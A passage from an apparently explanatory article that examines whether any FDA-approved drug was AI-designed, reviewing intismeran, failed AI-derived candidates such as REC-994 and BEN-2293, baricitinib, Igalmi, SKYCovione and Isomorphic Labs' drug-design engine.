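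Melanoma may also be unusually well suited to this approach. Sunlight causes many mutations in skin cells, so the algorithm often has many to choose from, and Keytruda already works well against the disease. A tumour with few mutations may offer fewer than 34 good neoantigens. Merck lists nine Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials of intismeran, including some in lung, bladder and kidney cancer, which will show whether the result holds outside melanoma.

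### The application to the FDA

Merck and Moderna had not announced an FDA application when they released the full results. They said they were "engaging with regulatory authorities," a phrase companies commonly use before they file.

Intismeran would need a biologics license application. If the companies filed one at the end of 2026 and the FDA granted priority review, the agency would aim to decide around the end of August 2027. The FDA can move faster for a promising cancer treatment, but Takeda will probably still get its decision on zasocitinib first, in March.

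The mRNA differs for every patient, so nobody can test each version in a trial before using it. The FDA would in effect have to approve a process, including the algorithm and the factory, based on how patients did as a group.

### Was intismeran "discovered with AI"?

After the August announcement, many people in the technology industry wrote on X that cancer vaccines were "now being discovered with AI". Transformer called this "a huge stretch".

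AI can reasonably be given some credit, because the algorithm determines which neoantigens each vaccine encodes, and therefore much of the mRNA sequence. INTerpath-001 had about 760 people in its vaccine group, and experts could hardly have compared thousands of fragments by hand for each of them. Intismeran arguably fits the narrow definition of an AI-designed drug better than zasocitinib does.

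It is still wrong to say that AI discovered intismeran. Scientists came up with the idea of training T cells against a patient's own mutations, and developed the mRNA technology and the fatty particles that deliver it. The algorithm fills in one part of that design. Primack and Rychlewski make a similar objection, describing this use of AI as decision-making for individual patients rather than drug development. They go too far in calling the treatment "an existing medicine", which is true of Keytruda but not of intismeran, because Moderna makes a new mRNA sequence for each person.

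Timing also counts against the claim, at least if it refers to recent AI. Transformer points out that intismeran was in human trials before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It says Phase 1 began in September 2022, but the trial must have started earlier, because Phase 2b was already enrolling patients in 2019. The earlier start strengthens the argument that chatbots had nothing to do with the vaccine's origin. But it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, because scientists were using neural networks to predict HLA binding long before then.

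Intismeran is best described as a human invention in which an algorithm designs part of each dose. That makes it an AI-derived candidate in the broad sense, and anyone who counts it as one should explain why.

The algorithm's contribution to the clinical benefit is unknown. INTerpath-001 compared the whole vaccine with a placebo, so its result reflects the mRNA, the delivery particles and the choice of neoantigens together. A simple rule, such as choosing mutations in the tumour's most active genes, might have worked nearly as well, particularly because the vaccine has room for 34 neoantigens. Testing that would require a trial comparing vaccines based on the algorithm with vaccines based on the simple rule.

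## AI-derived candidates that failed or were dropped

Zasocitinib, rentosertib, GB-0895 and intismeran reached Phase 3, but several well-publicized AI-derived candidates ended in Phase 1 or Phase 2. Developers may drop a candidate because the target was wrong, the molecule was unsuitable, or they no longer want to pay for the program. Software that designs better molecules can help only with the second of these problems.

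### Exscientia's DSP-1181 and EXS-21546

DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, is usually described as the first AI-designed drug tested in people. The Oxford company Exscientia designed it with the Japanese drugmaker Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma. In January 2020, the companies announced the start of a Phase 1 trial in Japan, in a statement reprinted in the University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate* (2020).

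Exscientia's software proposed molecules and predicted their properties. Chemists chose which ones to make, and the software used measurements of those molecules in the next round. Sumitomo contributed its experience with the receptor family that includes the target, the serotonin receptor 5-HT1A. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, the partners said this stage took less than 12 months, compared with an average of 4.5 years.

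Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181 after Phase 1, reportedly because the results did not meet its criteria. Phase 1 mainly measures safety and how the body handles a drug, so a failure there is more likely to be due to the molecule than the target. Sumitomo also continued to work on the target, the 5-HT1A receptor. In late 2023, Exscientia reported that DSP-0038, another drug it had designed for Sumitomo that activates 5-HT1A, was still in Phase 1. Better design might therefore have saved DSP-1181.

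Exscientia designed EXS-21546 to treat cancer by blocking the A2A receptors on T cells. Many tumours build up adenosine, a chemical that suppresses T cells by binding to those receptors. The company also used its software to look for suitable patients, and in December 2022 it presented a gene signature, the adenosine burden score, meant to identify the people most likely to respond (Exscientia, 2022).

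A Phase 1/2 trial tested the drug with Opdivo, an antibody that blocks PD-1, in people with kidney or lung cancer. Exscientia stopped the trial in October 2023. It said the drug would probably have to block the receptor strongly and for a long time, and that it would be "challenging" to reach a suitable therapeutic index, the gap between the dose that works and the dose that harms.

Occupying 99% of the receptors instead of 90% takes 11 times as much drug, because the required concentration rises from nine times K<sub>d</sub> to 99 times K<sub>d</sub>, by the same formula as for GB-0895. Adenosine competes for the same receptors, which raises the required dose further. A molecule that bound more tightly or stayed in the body longer would need a smaller dose.

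The investment essay *When Innovation Becomes Narrative* uses EXS-21546 as its main example of AI's failure to deliver and argues that "the molecule wasn't the problem". Exscientia's own explanation suggests otherwise, since a poor therapeutic index is largely a property of the molecule. (The essay also calls EXS-21546 the first AI-designed molecule in human trials, but DSP-1181 was earlier.)

The target may also have been a problem. Endpoints News' *Exscientia ends cancer study as it focuses on other trials* reported that Exscientia said it still believed in the A2A mechanism and offered its follow-up compounds to partners. But the company ended its own research on the target. pharmaphorum's *Exscientia trims pipeline to focus on top cancer prospects* quoted its chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, as saying it would concentrate on "well-understood development challenges". A better molecule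 would have tested the mechanism more fairly, but it might still have failed.

### BenevolentAI's BEN-2293

BenevolentAI, a London company known for suggesting the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, used AI to choose the target of BEN-2293, an eczema cream. The company's software maps known links between genes, diseases and drugs, taken from scientific papers and databases, and predicts missing ones. For eczema, it suggested the Trk receptors, which respond to nerve growth factor and related proteins. Blocking them was supposed to relieve both itch and inflammation.

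A Phase 2a trial compared BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 cream with a placebo cream in 91 people with mild to moderate eczema. The company announced in April 2023 that BEN-2293 had met its primary endpoint of safety and tolerability, but it had not reduced itch or inflammation more than the placebo did.

The drug most likely failed because blocking Trk receptors doesn't do much for eczema. Alternatively, too little of it may have got through the skin to the nerves, in which case a better molecule or cream might have worked. BenevolentAI did not pursue that possibility, and within weeks it announced that it would cut about half its staff. After another restructuring, it left the Amsterdam stock exchange in March 2025 and merged with Osaka Holdings (Rogelberg, 2025, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*).

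### Verge Genomics' VRG50635

Verge Genomics, a California company, looked for drug targets in human tissue rather than in mice, which are poor models of many brain diseases. It used machine learning to analyse gene activity in the brains and spinal cords of people who had died of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The analysis identified a possible target in PIKfyve, an enzyme that helps cells sort and recycle their contents. In laboratory experiments, blocking PIKfyve helped diseased nerve cells survive.

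VRG50635, a pill that blocks PIKfyve, never got past Phase 1. Verge tested it in healthy volunteers and then in people with ALS, but reportedly stopped in late 2024 after an early look at the patient data showed no sign of benefit. PharmaVoice counts the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks.

The target is again the most likely cause of the failure. As with the enzyme in the kidney example, a gene's unusual activity in dying nerve cells may be a result of the disease rather than its cause. Human tissue avoids the differences between mice and people but doesn't solve this problem, because the samples come from the end of the disease. A better molecule would have helped only if VRG50635 had failed to block enough PIKfyve in the brain and spinal cord.

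### How Recursion searches for drugs by photographing cells

Recursion, a Salt Lake City company that took over Exscientia in 2024, began with a method that doesn't require researchers to know a drug's target in advance. It relies on the fact that a cell's appearance often changes when one of its genes stops working.

1. Researchers grow human cells in thousands of tiny wells and switch off a gene whose loss causes a disease.
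2. They stain parts of the cells, such as the nucleus and the internal skeleton, with fluorescent dyes.
3. They add a different compound to each well, usually one that chemists already know.
4. Automated microscopes photograph every well.
5. A machine-learning model converts each photograph into a list of numbers that describes how the cells look.
6. The software looks for compounds that make the diseased cells look healthy again.

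A simplified version of the last step treats each list of numbers as a point in space. Let h be the average position of healthy cells, d the position of diseased cells, and t the position of diseased cells after treatment. The extent of the rescue is:

rescue = (t − d) · (h − d) / |h − d|²

A score of 1 means that the compound moved the cells all the way back to healthy along the line between the two states, and 0 means no movement along that line. Movement in any other direction suggests that the compound is doing something else to the cells.

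Suppose the model describes cells with only two numbers, with healthy cells at (0, 0) and diseased cells at (10, 0). Compound X moves the diseased cells to (2, 1), and compound Y moves them to (1, 9). Y has the higher rescue score, 0.9 against 0.8, but X is more promising because Y shifts the second number, which is unrelated to the disease, by 9, while X shifts it by only 1.

The method can find treatments that nobody would have proposed from theory. Its main weakness is that it tests compounds on cells that spend days in a dish, without blood flow or an immune system, while a patient's disease may develop over decades. A compound can also restore a cell's appearance without correcting whatever harms the patient.

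### REC-994: early promise that faded

Recursion first used this approach on cerebral cavernous malformation (CCM), in which clusters of leaky, abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can cause seizures and strokes. The work began when Chris Gibson, the company's co-founder and later chief executive, was a graduate student at the University of Utah. The first version of the platform pointed to a compound that neutralizes superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen, according to Fierce Biotech's *Recursion's phase 2 brain disease trial yields scant evidence of efficacy*. The compound, which became REC-994, was an existing molecule that AI matched to the disease rather than a new one that AI designed.

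The Phase 2 trial, SYCAMORE, randomly assigned 62 patients to 200 mg a day, 400 mg a day or placebo, without telling patients or staff who was taking what. Patients enrolled between March 2022 and June 2023. The primary endpoint was safety and tolerability, and brain scans and symptoms were secondary measures, according to Recursion. After 12 months, patients could join an extension in which those on placebo or the lower dose switched to 400 mg. About 80% of those who had finished the first year joined.

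In September 2024, Recursion announced that the trial had met its primary endpoint. However, neither patients nor doctors reported any improvement, according to BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy*. Medthority reported that new bleeds were about equally common in all three groups.

In February 2025, Recursion reported better results from the scans, with total lesion volume shrinking in 50% of patients on 400 mg, compared with 28% on placebo. Patients on 200 mg did about as well as those on placebo. Recursion (2025) also described "promising signals" on the modified Rankin scale, a standard measure of disability.

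With about 20 patients in each group, a gap of 22 percentage points is weak evidence. The approximate margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/20 + 0.28 × 0.72/20) ≈ 0.29

or 29 percentage points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −7 to +51 points. Recursion also examined many outcomes, and with so many comparisons some will look favourable by chance.

If REC-994 worked, patients who switched from placebo to 400 mg in the extension should have started to improve. They did not, and the earlier trends also disappeared in patients who had taken 400 mg from the start. Recursion ended the program in May 2025, saying the long-term results were similar to what it would expect without treatment, according to the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025).

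Patients tolerated REC-994 well, and the company did not blame the dose or the molecule. The drug most likely failed because neutralizing superoxide doesn't shrink these lesions in people, even though the drug had worked in laboratory models of the disease. A more potent compound might have done better, but the results contain no evidence of that.

In May 2026, the patient group took over development of REC-994 under a licence from Recursion and received the remaining drug supply and samples from the trial, as it announced in *REC-994 Assets Transferred*. It wants to find out which patients responded and to test REC-994 in combination with other drugs. Any group of responders it finds among 62 people will need confirmation in a new trial, because a pattern found in so few patients could easily be due to chance.

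### REC-4881: a program that continued

REC-4881, which also came from Recursion's early cell-imaging work, is a candidate treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis (FAP), an inherited disease in which mutations in the APC gene cause hundreds or thousands of polyps in the gut. Without treatment, nearly everyone with FAP eventually gets colorectal cancer, according to Recursion's *Preliminary Phase 1b/2 Data for REC-4881 in Familial Adenomatous Polyposis (FAP)* (2025). Surgeons usually remove the colon, but polyps can keep growing in what remains of the lower gut and in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine.

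Recursion screened thousands of compounds on cells without working APC. Those that blocked MEK1 and MEK2, two enzymes in a growth pathway, made the cells look more normal. The company then licensed REC-4881, an existing MEK inhibitor, from Takeda. In a presentation, Recursion (2025) reported that the drug reduced the number of polyps more than celecoxib did in mice with a similar mutation. The FDA approved celecoxib for familial adenomatous polyposis in 1999, but its maker withdrew that use in 2011 after failing to complete a study meant to confirm the benefit. No drug is now approved for the disease.

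The ongoing Phase 1b/2 trial, TUPELO, has no placebo group. The main results so far come from 12 patients aged 55 or over (Buntz, 2025, *Recursion’s AI-selected MEK drug cuts FAP polyp burden in small trial*). The patients took REC-4881 for about three months and then stopped for 12 weeks.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median change in polyp burden, week 13 | 43% reduction |
| Median change in polyp burden, week 25, after 12 weeks off the drug | 53% reduction |
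| Patients who still had a reduction at week 25 | 9 of 11 |
| Patients whose duodenal disease improved by stage | 40% |
| Patients with a severe (grade 3) side effect from the drug | 15.8% |

Recursion still reported these efficacy figures in its first-quarter 2026 results. They are encouraging because polyps in FAP seldom shrink without treatment. Even if each patient's polyps had been as likely to shrink as to grow, there would have been only about a 3% chance of a reduction in nine or more of 11 patients. The trial's rules also require doctors to leave polyps of up to 10 mm in place, so the reduction is less likely to be due to doctors removing them.

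The deeper reduction at week 25 needs more caution. It would be surprising if the polyps kept shrinking after patients stopped taking the drug, and with so few patients, losing one from the analysis can shift the median considerably. REC-994 also looked promising at first, and its trial, unlike this one, had a placebo group.

Safety matters more than it would for most cancer drugs, because people with FAP might take this drug for decades. The most common side effects include an acne-like rash and raised levels of a muscle enzyme, both typical of MEK inhibitors. A molecule that acted mainly in the gut might cause fewer side effects elsewhere in the body, so better design could still help.

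The trial now accepts patients from the age of 18 and is testing another dosing schedule. Recursion scheduled a presentation of updated results and registry data on other people with FAP for 2 November 2026. On 18 November, Griffith (2026) reported in *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design* that the company had agreed with the FDA on the design of a Phase 3 trial, to start in the second half of 2027. The Phase 3 endpoint will be a new measure based on adenomas, the precancerous polyps that define the disease.

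The agreement makes the FDA less likely to object to the design later, but it doesn't mean the agency thinks the drug works. Patients will also care whether fewer polyps mean fewer operations and cancers.

### Sorting the failures by cause

REC-3964, a Recursion drug meant to prevent *C. difficile* gut infections, is the clearest case of a candidate dropped for commercial reasons. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, when Recursion cut its pipeline in May 2025, it cited changes in the available treatments and its own priorities, and began looking for another company to license the drug. *When Innovation Becomes Narrative* lists the drug only as discontinued, which makes it look like a scientific failure.

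| Candidate | What AI contributed | Most likely cause | Could better molecule design have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Molecule | Unsuitable molecule | Possibly |
| EXS-21546 | Molecule and patient selection | Unsuitable molecule, perhaps also the target | Possibly |
| BEN-2293 | Target | Wrong target | Probably not |
| VRG50635 | Target | Wrong target | Probably not |
| REC-994 | Match between an existing molecule and a disease | Wrong biological mechanism | Probably not |
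| REC-3964 | Not the reason for stopping | Commercial decision | No |

These are a few well-known cases, so they can't show how common each cause is among all failures. The causes are also partly guesswork, because companies rarely publish enough to tell whether the target was wrong or the molecule didn't reach it. But AI helped choose the biological approach for BEN-2293, VRG50635 and REC-994, and that approach is the most likely reason they failed. This fits Santoro's view that finding targets is the harder problem for AI.

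Recursion's May 2025 cuts followed its merger with Exscientia. A spokesperson told Rogelberg that the cuts were "data-driven" and a planned result of the merger. Both could be true, though money can influence decisions that companies describe as scientific. Recursion also paused REC-4539, a cancer drug, that month, but it had given the drug to a first patient by its first-quarter report in 2026, so a 2025 count of failures that included the drug would have been wrong a year later.

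Scott Schoenhaus, an analyst at KeyBanc, blamed much of the field's slow progress on high interest rates and scarce funding. Venture investment in AI drug companies was about $1.8 billion in 2021 and about half that in 2025 as of September. A lack of money can explain why a company drops its weaker programs, but not why BEN-2293 did no better than placebo.

### Would today's methods have done better?

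These failures are poor evidence of what an AI system built in 2026 can do, because the programs used older technology. Exscientia designed DSP-1181 before 2020, and Recursion's search for a CCM drug began with Gibson's graduate work. Machine learning has improved greatly since then.

REC-4881, like REC-994, came from old technology. Recursion's *POSITIVE PHASE 1B/2 RESULTS FROM ONGOING REC-4881 TUPELO TRIAL* (2025) attributes the finding about MEK to the "earliest version" of its platform. Anyone who discounts REC-994 because its method was old should also give today's software little credit for REC-4881.

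The reply is more convincing for some failures than for others. Recursion (2026) told investors in August that it now gets from target to candidate in about 18 months by making roughly 330 compounds, compared with industry benchmarks of about four years and 2,500 compounds. Better chemistry might have rescued DSP-1181 or EXS-21546. But if Trk receptors were the wrong target, it would have done little for BEN-2293, because a similar drug would have reached the same result sooner.

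*When Innovation Becomes Narrative* argues that AI is likely to follow the same course as two earlier advances. Automated screening of large chemical libraries and the sequencing of the human genome each removed a real obstacle, but the share of drugs that succeeded in trials did not rise to match. The comparison is fair for tools that only speed up chemistry, but less so if AI gets better at predicting which targets matter in patients.

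Recursion is trying to find better drug targets. With Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, it has grown more than a trillion human nerve cells from stem cells and used models to compare the effects of more than 17,000 genes. Researchers use the models to predict which genes behave like known causes of neurological disease, then test the predictions in further experiments. This search is much larger than the one that produced REC-994, and it starts from genetic causes of disease. But it still relies on cells in a dish, and only trials in patients can show whether the targets are better.

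Those trials are a long way off. Genentech moved the first neuroscience target from the collaboration into a joint discovery program in August 2026, and the partners still have to find a drug that acts on it. REC-7735, a cancer drug that Recursion says it designed in ten months, should produce its first trial data in the first half of 2028. It acts on PI3K, a target that other companies' drugs had already validated, so the trial will mainly test Recursion's chemistry.

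## Approved medicines in which AI or computation played a part

Three approved products come closest to contradicting the claim that the FDA has never approved an AI-designed drug. Baricitinib, an arthritis pill, became a COVID-19 treatment after an AI company proposed it, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. Igalmi, which the FDA approved the same year, is a new form of an old sedative, and its maker credits AI with finding the use. People had discovered both molecules long before any AI was involved. SKYCovione, a South Korean COVID-19 vaccine, is built on a protein particle that scientists designed by computer, but the FDA has never approved it.

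### How BenevolentAI arrived at baricitinib

Baricitinib (Olumiant) blocks JAK1 and JAK2, enzymes related to the one zasocitinib blocks. This reduces several inflammatory signals. Chemists at the US company Incyte discovered it, and the FDA approved it for rheumatoid arthritis in 2018. In January 2020, BenevolentAI began looking for an approved drug that might treat the new coronavirus.

Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021), in *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19*, give the company's own account of the search. They used the company's knowledge graph, its map of links between genes, proteins, diseases and drugs. Nearly a fifth of the links came only from software that reads scientific papers. The search had six steps:

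1. The graph contained little about the new virus, so the software read recent papers on coronaviruses and added about 40,000 links.
2. Researchers asked the graph which human proteins were most closely associated with the virus, and exported 556 of them.
3. A program mapped the interactions between those proteins and grouped them into clusters. After narrowing the map to proteins linked to viral entry, the researchers noticed a small cluster involved in endocytosis, the process by which a cell takes in material from its surface. They suspected that the virus entered cells this way.
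4. They added more proteins linked to endocytosis and inflammation, and the program redrew the map.
5. They asked for approved drugs that act on both the endocytosis cluster and a cluster of inflammatory proteins. The graph returned 16.
6. They compared each drug's potency with the amount that circulates in a patient's blood at normal doses, and chose baricitinib.

The last step was ordinary pharmacology. One of the proteins the researchers wanted to block was AAK1, an enzyme that helps control endocytosis. The formula used for GB-0895, C / (C + K<sub>d</sub>), gives a rough estimate of the fraction of AAK1 each of the three leading drugs would occupy. Drugs are often weaker in living cells than in a test tube, so K<sub>d</sub> is first multiplied by the loss of potency that Smith and colleagues list.

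| Drug | Unbound drug in blood (nanomolar) | K<sub>d</sub> for AAK1 (nanomolar) | Loss of potency in cells | Estimated share of AAK1 occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | 8 | 11 | 1–5 times | 13–42% |
| Baricitinib | 68 | 13 | 2–5 times | 51–72% |
| Fedratinib | 170 | 35 | 30–100 times | 5–14% |

Sunitinib binds AAK1 slightly more tightly than baricitinib, but too little of it circulates in the blood to block AAK1 effectively. At that level it would also occupy only about 3% of even its best inflammatory target. These estimates are loose because nobody had measured how well the drugs blocked AAK1 inside cells, and Smith and colleagues concede that their method was "not very accurate".

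The search took 48 hours. The software read the literature and narrowed the candidates to 16 drugs, while people chose the questions, recognized that endocytosis was important and made the final selection. Smith and colleagues emphasize the "considerable guidance" that human intuition provided.

One success also doesn't show how often such searches work. Smith and colleagues mention another group that used a knowledge graph to list 41 approved drugs as possible treatments for COVID-19. Steroids on that list had some benefit, hydroxychloroquine generally did not, and most of the others never had a randomized trial for the disease.

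### What the COVID-19 trials found

Laboratory tests supported the prediction. *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence‐predicted testing in COVID‐19 patients* reported that the drug bound AAK1 and two related enzymes at nanomolar concentrations and reduced infection in small clumps of human liver cells.

The evidence in patients came mainly from three trials and a smaller substudy, which the FDA summarizes in its *Frequently Asked Questions on Olumiant (Baricitinib) for the Treatment of COVID-19* (2022). The table gives deaths within about four weeks.

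| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Died, baricitinib | Died, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID I | 1,033 | Placebo; both groups also took remdesivir, an antiviral | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| COVID II | 1,525 | Placebo | 8.1% | 13.3% |
| COVID II substudy, patients on ventilators or similar support | 101 | Placebo | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Usual care, without a placebo | 12% | 14% |

COVID I met its primary endpoint, but the gain was small. Patients on baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days, compared with eight on placebo. Smith and colleagues emphasize the patients who needed the most oxygen short of a ventilator, whose recovery time fell from 18 days to 10. That subgroup result is encouraging, but the overall figure is a better guide to the drug's average effect.

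COVID II missed its primary endpoint. The share of patients who died or needed more breathing support was 27.8% on baricitinib and 30.5% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But clearly fewer patients died on baricitinib. Death is the outcome that matters most here, and the other trials also found fewer deaths with the drug.

RECOVERY gives the best estimate of how much baricitinib helps, because it was by far the largest trial. Its results amount to about one death prevented for every 80 patients treated, whereas COVID II's suggest one for every 19. RECOVERY had no placebo, but that matters less when the outcome is death.

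None of these trials shows whether BenevolentAI was right about endocytosis. Doctors already knew that baricitinib reduces inflammation, and that effect alone could explain the benefit. Researchers also compared baricitinib with the steroid dexamethasone in patients who were all taking remdesivir, but stopped the trial early because they were unlikely to find a difference. Smith and colleagues speculate that baricitinib's antiviral effect matters only when patients aren't taking another antiviral. The idea is reasonable, but the trials didn't test it, and the company had an obvious interest in it.

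BenevolentAI suggested a drug that worked, but its reason for choosing the drug may have been partly wrong. The 2026 review *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* describes AI as speeding up the development of the hypothesis, which still needed testing in the laboratory and in patients.

The FDA authorized baricitinib with remdesivir for emergency use against COVID-19 on 19 November 2020, and on its own in July 2021. Emergency authorization requires less evidence than approval. On 10 May 2022, the FDA approved it for COVID-19 in hospitalized adults who need oxygen or breathing support. The FDA called this a "new indication", meaning a new use for a drug already on sale, and didn't mention AI in its announcement. Baricitinib for COVID-19 is an FDA-approved, AI-derived treatment in the broad sense, but not an AI-designed drug.

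### Igalmi and BioXcel's account of its discovery

Igalmi is a film that dissolves under the tongue or inside the lower lip. It contains dexmedetomidine, which US hospitals have used since 1999 as an intravenous sedative. In April 2022, the FDA approved the film for acute agitation in adults with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. BioSpace covered the decision under the headline *A Win for AI*.

The film reduced agitation more than placebo did in two Phase 3 trials. Two hours after a dose, scores on a standard agitation scale of 5 to 35 had fallen by about 9.6 points on Igalmi and 4.9 on placebo, according to Derman (2026), in *FDA Approves Dexmedetomidine for At-Home Schizophrenia, Bipolar Agitation*. AI's part in discovering this use is much harder to establish than the film's effectiveness.

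Vimal Mehta, chief executive of Igalmi's developer, BioXcel Therapeutics, gave the fullest description of the process in an interview for *AI Helps BioXcel Meet Unmet Medical Needs* (Miseta, 2020). BioXcel's staff decided to work on agitation, then wrote search queries of 100 to 5,000 words. Software scanned millions of publications for direct and indirect connections between diseases, drugs and mechanisms. It found several drugs with similar mechanisms, and BioXcel chose dexmedetomidine because it had all the properties the company wanted. The sedative had also gone off patent in 2017, so BioXcel could buy the ingredient and make its own product.

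PharmaVoice's *Discovered by AI* (2018) listed the film among BioXcel's AI-discovered candidates three and a half years before its approval. The company repeated the claim in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), which credits its platform with "the identification of dexmedetomidine".

But all of this evidence comes from BioXcel, which was promoting itself to investors as an AI company. Mehta didn't name the other drugs the software found or explain how it ranked them. BioXcel appears never to have published a step-by-step account like BenevolentAI's, so outsiders can't judge how much the software contributed.

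The connection was also fairly easy to make without AI. Alzforum, a website about Alzheimer's research, cites studies from 2007 and 2009 that associated dexmedetomidine with less delirium in intensive care than two other sedatives. Agitation is a common symptom of delirium, and BioXcel notes in its annual report that doctors had used the drug for agitated delirium. A psychiatrist familiar with intensive care could have thought of trying it for agitation in schizophrenia.

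Still, nobody else had brought such a product to market in the two decades since 1999. AI may have helped BioXcel notice a possibility that others had overlooked. But much of the practical innovation was putting a low dose into a film that an agitated patient can take without an injection, and BioXcel doesn't credit AI with that.

The FDA's 2022 letter about Igalmi's packaging, *NDA 215390/S-001 Supplement Approval*, also reflects the drug's age. It refers to section 505(b)(2) of US drug law, which allows a company to rely partly on evidence it didn't produce, such as the FDA's earlier findings on the same ingredient.

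On 16 November 2026, as executives were disputing Amodei's forecasts, Teva announced that the FDA had approved Igalmi film for use at home. Until then, patients could take it only under a health worker's supervision. The main new evidence was a 12-week trial. *Ahead of the FDA Action Date* (Walters, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled about 246 people and recorded 2,628 episodes of agitation. No one taking Igalmi dropped out because of side effects.

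Teva had bought Igalmi in late October, after BioXcel filed for bankruptcy in August (Corbit, 2026, *Teva Targets BioXcel’s IGALMI and BXCL501 Assets in Strategic Acquisition Deal*). Igalmi, the first drug to be called a win for AI, had earned just $0.6 million in 2025. BioXcel had cut its sales effort to save money, so the weak sales don't show that the software picked badly.

### SKYCovione's computer-designed particle

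The case that a computer helped design something new in the medicine is stronger for SKYCovione than for baricitinib or Igalmi. South Korea's drug regulator approved the vaccine in June 2022. The Korean company SK bioscience makes it using a protein particle designed at the University of Washington.

The particle is a hollow ball that assembles itself from two kinds of protein. Its surface displays 60 copies of the part of the coronavirus that attaches to human cells. Immune cells respond more strongly to copies in a dense, regular pattern than to copies floating freely.

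The scientists designed the ball from natural proteins that already form groups of three or five. A program called Rosetta arranged 20 groups of three and 12 groups of five into a symmetrical shape and searched for positions where their surfaces fitted together. It then changed the amino acids where the groups touched, looking for low-energy combinations, which should hold together. The scientists made the most promising designs in the laboratory and checked which assembled correctly.

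Rosetta scores each design with equations for the forces between atoms, combined with statistics from known protein structures. The scientists published the particle in 2016, several years before neural networks became the main tool for much of protein design. Under a strict definition, then, the software was not AI. The FDA's broader description of AI arguably covers Rosetta, as it does the simulations behind zasocitinib. Rosetta designed only the scaffold, and the part that trains the immune system to recognize the virus came from the virus itself.

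The vaccine contradicts the broad claim that no regulator has approved a medicine containing a computer-designed protein, but not a claim limited to the FDA, which never approved it.

### Approvals outside the United States

No regulator outside the United States appears to have approved an AI-designed drug by early December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's editors knew of no AI-discovered or AI-designed drug with full approval when they last checked on 18 November. Zasocitinib was still under review in Europe, and rentosertib had just entered Phase 3 in China.

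Other countries have approved some of the same borderline cases. Japan approved baricitinib for COVID-19 pneumonia in April 2021, more than a year before the FDA did, and Britain approved SKYCovione in 2023. BioXcel had not applied for approval of Igalmi abroad when it filed its 2025 annual report.

### The wording under which the claim holds

As far as public records show, the FDA had approved no AI-designed drug by early December 2026, if "AI-designed" means that the active ingredient is a new molecule designed mainly by machine learning.

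The word "new" matters because the usual narrow definition covers molecules that a machine-learning system mainly "generated or chose", and someone could argue that BioXcel's software chose dexmedetomidine, though it didn't create the molecule. "Machine learning" excludes older design programs and physics-based simulation, and "mainly" allows for the chemists who work on every drug. The reference to public records is necessary because the FDA doesn't require companies to disclose how they found a molecule, so AI could have contributed more to an approved drug than anyone outside its maker knows.

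| Looser wording | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA has never approved an AI-discovered drug | Disputable | Igalmi counts if "discovered" includes finding a new use and BioXcel's account is accurate |
| The FDA has never approved a treatment that AI helped to find | False | Baricitinib for COVID-19 |
| The FDA has never approved a drug designed with the help of computers | False | Dorzolamide, a glaucoma drug from 1994 that chemists designed partly with computer models |
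| No regulator has approved a medicine containing a computer-designed protein | False | SKYCovione |

Journalists often use "discovered" and "designed" interchangeably, and AIAIAI.FYI's statement covers both, but only the claim about design is safe. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, that claim will probably still be true, because simulation and chemists did most of the design, but few readers will find it as striking.

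## Isomorphic Labs and the AI companies entering drug discovery

Isomorphic Labs, a London company that grew out of Google DeepMind, had raised about $7.7 billion by November 2026 but had not tested a drug in a person. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set it up in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, Isomorphic's founder and chief executive, stepped down as head of DeepMind in August 2026, according to Yicai's *当AI开始“造药”* (2026). DeepMind had disbanded its AlphaFold team the month before, and some of the team joined Isomorphic, according to Huxiu's *诺奖得主，融了330亿* (2026).

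### From AlphaFold to IsoDDE

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids, partly by comparing the protein with its relatives in other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. A neural network trained on known structures combines thousands of such clues.

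AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including possible drugs, which researchers call co-folding. It starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step until they form a plausible structure. This shows a chemist where a molecule would probably sit on its target, but not how tightly it would bind.

AlphaFold 3 is also less accurate for proteins and drugs unlike those in its training data. This is a serious weakness in drug discovery, because the most valuable targets are often new ones with few known drugs.

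Isomorphic announced its own system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), in February 2026. Isomorphic Labs (2026) describes three advances over AlphaFold 3: IsoDDE predicts structures more accurately for unfamiliar proteins and drugs, estimates how strongly a molecule binds, and finds pockets on a protein where a drug might bind, even if no known drug binds there. Chemists need all three to choose which molecules to make.

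### The benchmark results

The main structure test, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–drug complexes with experimentally determined structures, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). The test's hardest category contains the complexes least like a model's training data.

*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) gives the usual criteria for a correct prediction. One is that the drug's atoms are, on a particular kind of average, less than 2 ångströms from their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.) The average is

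RMSD = √(Σd² / N)

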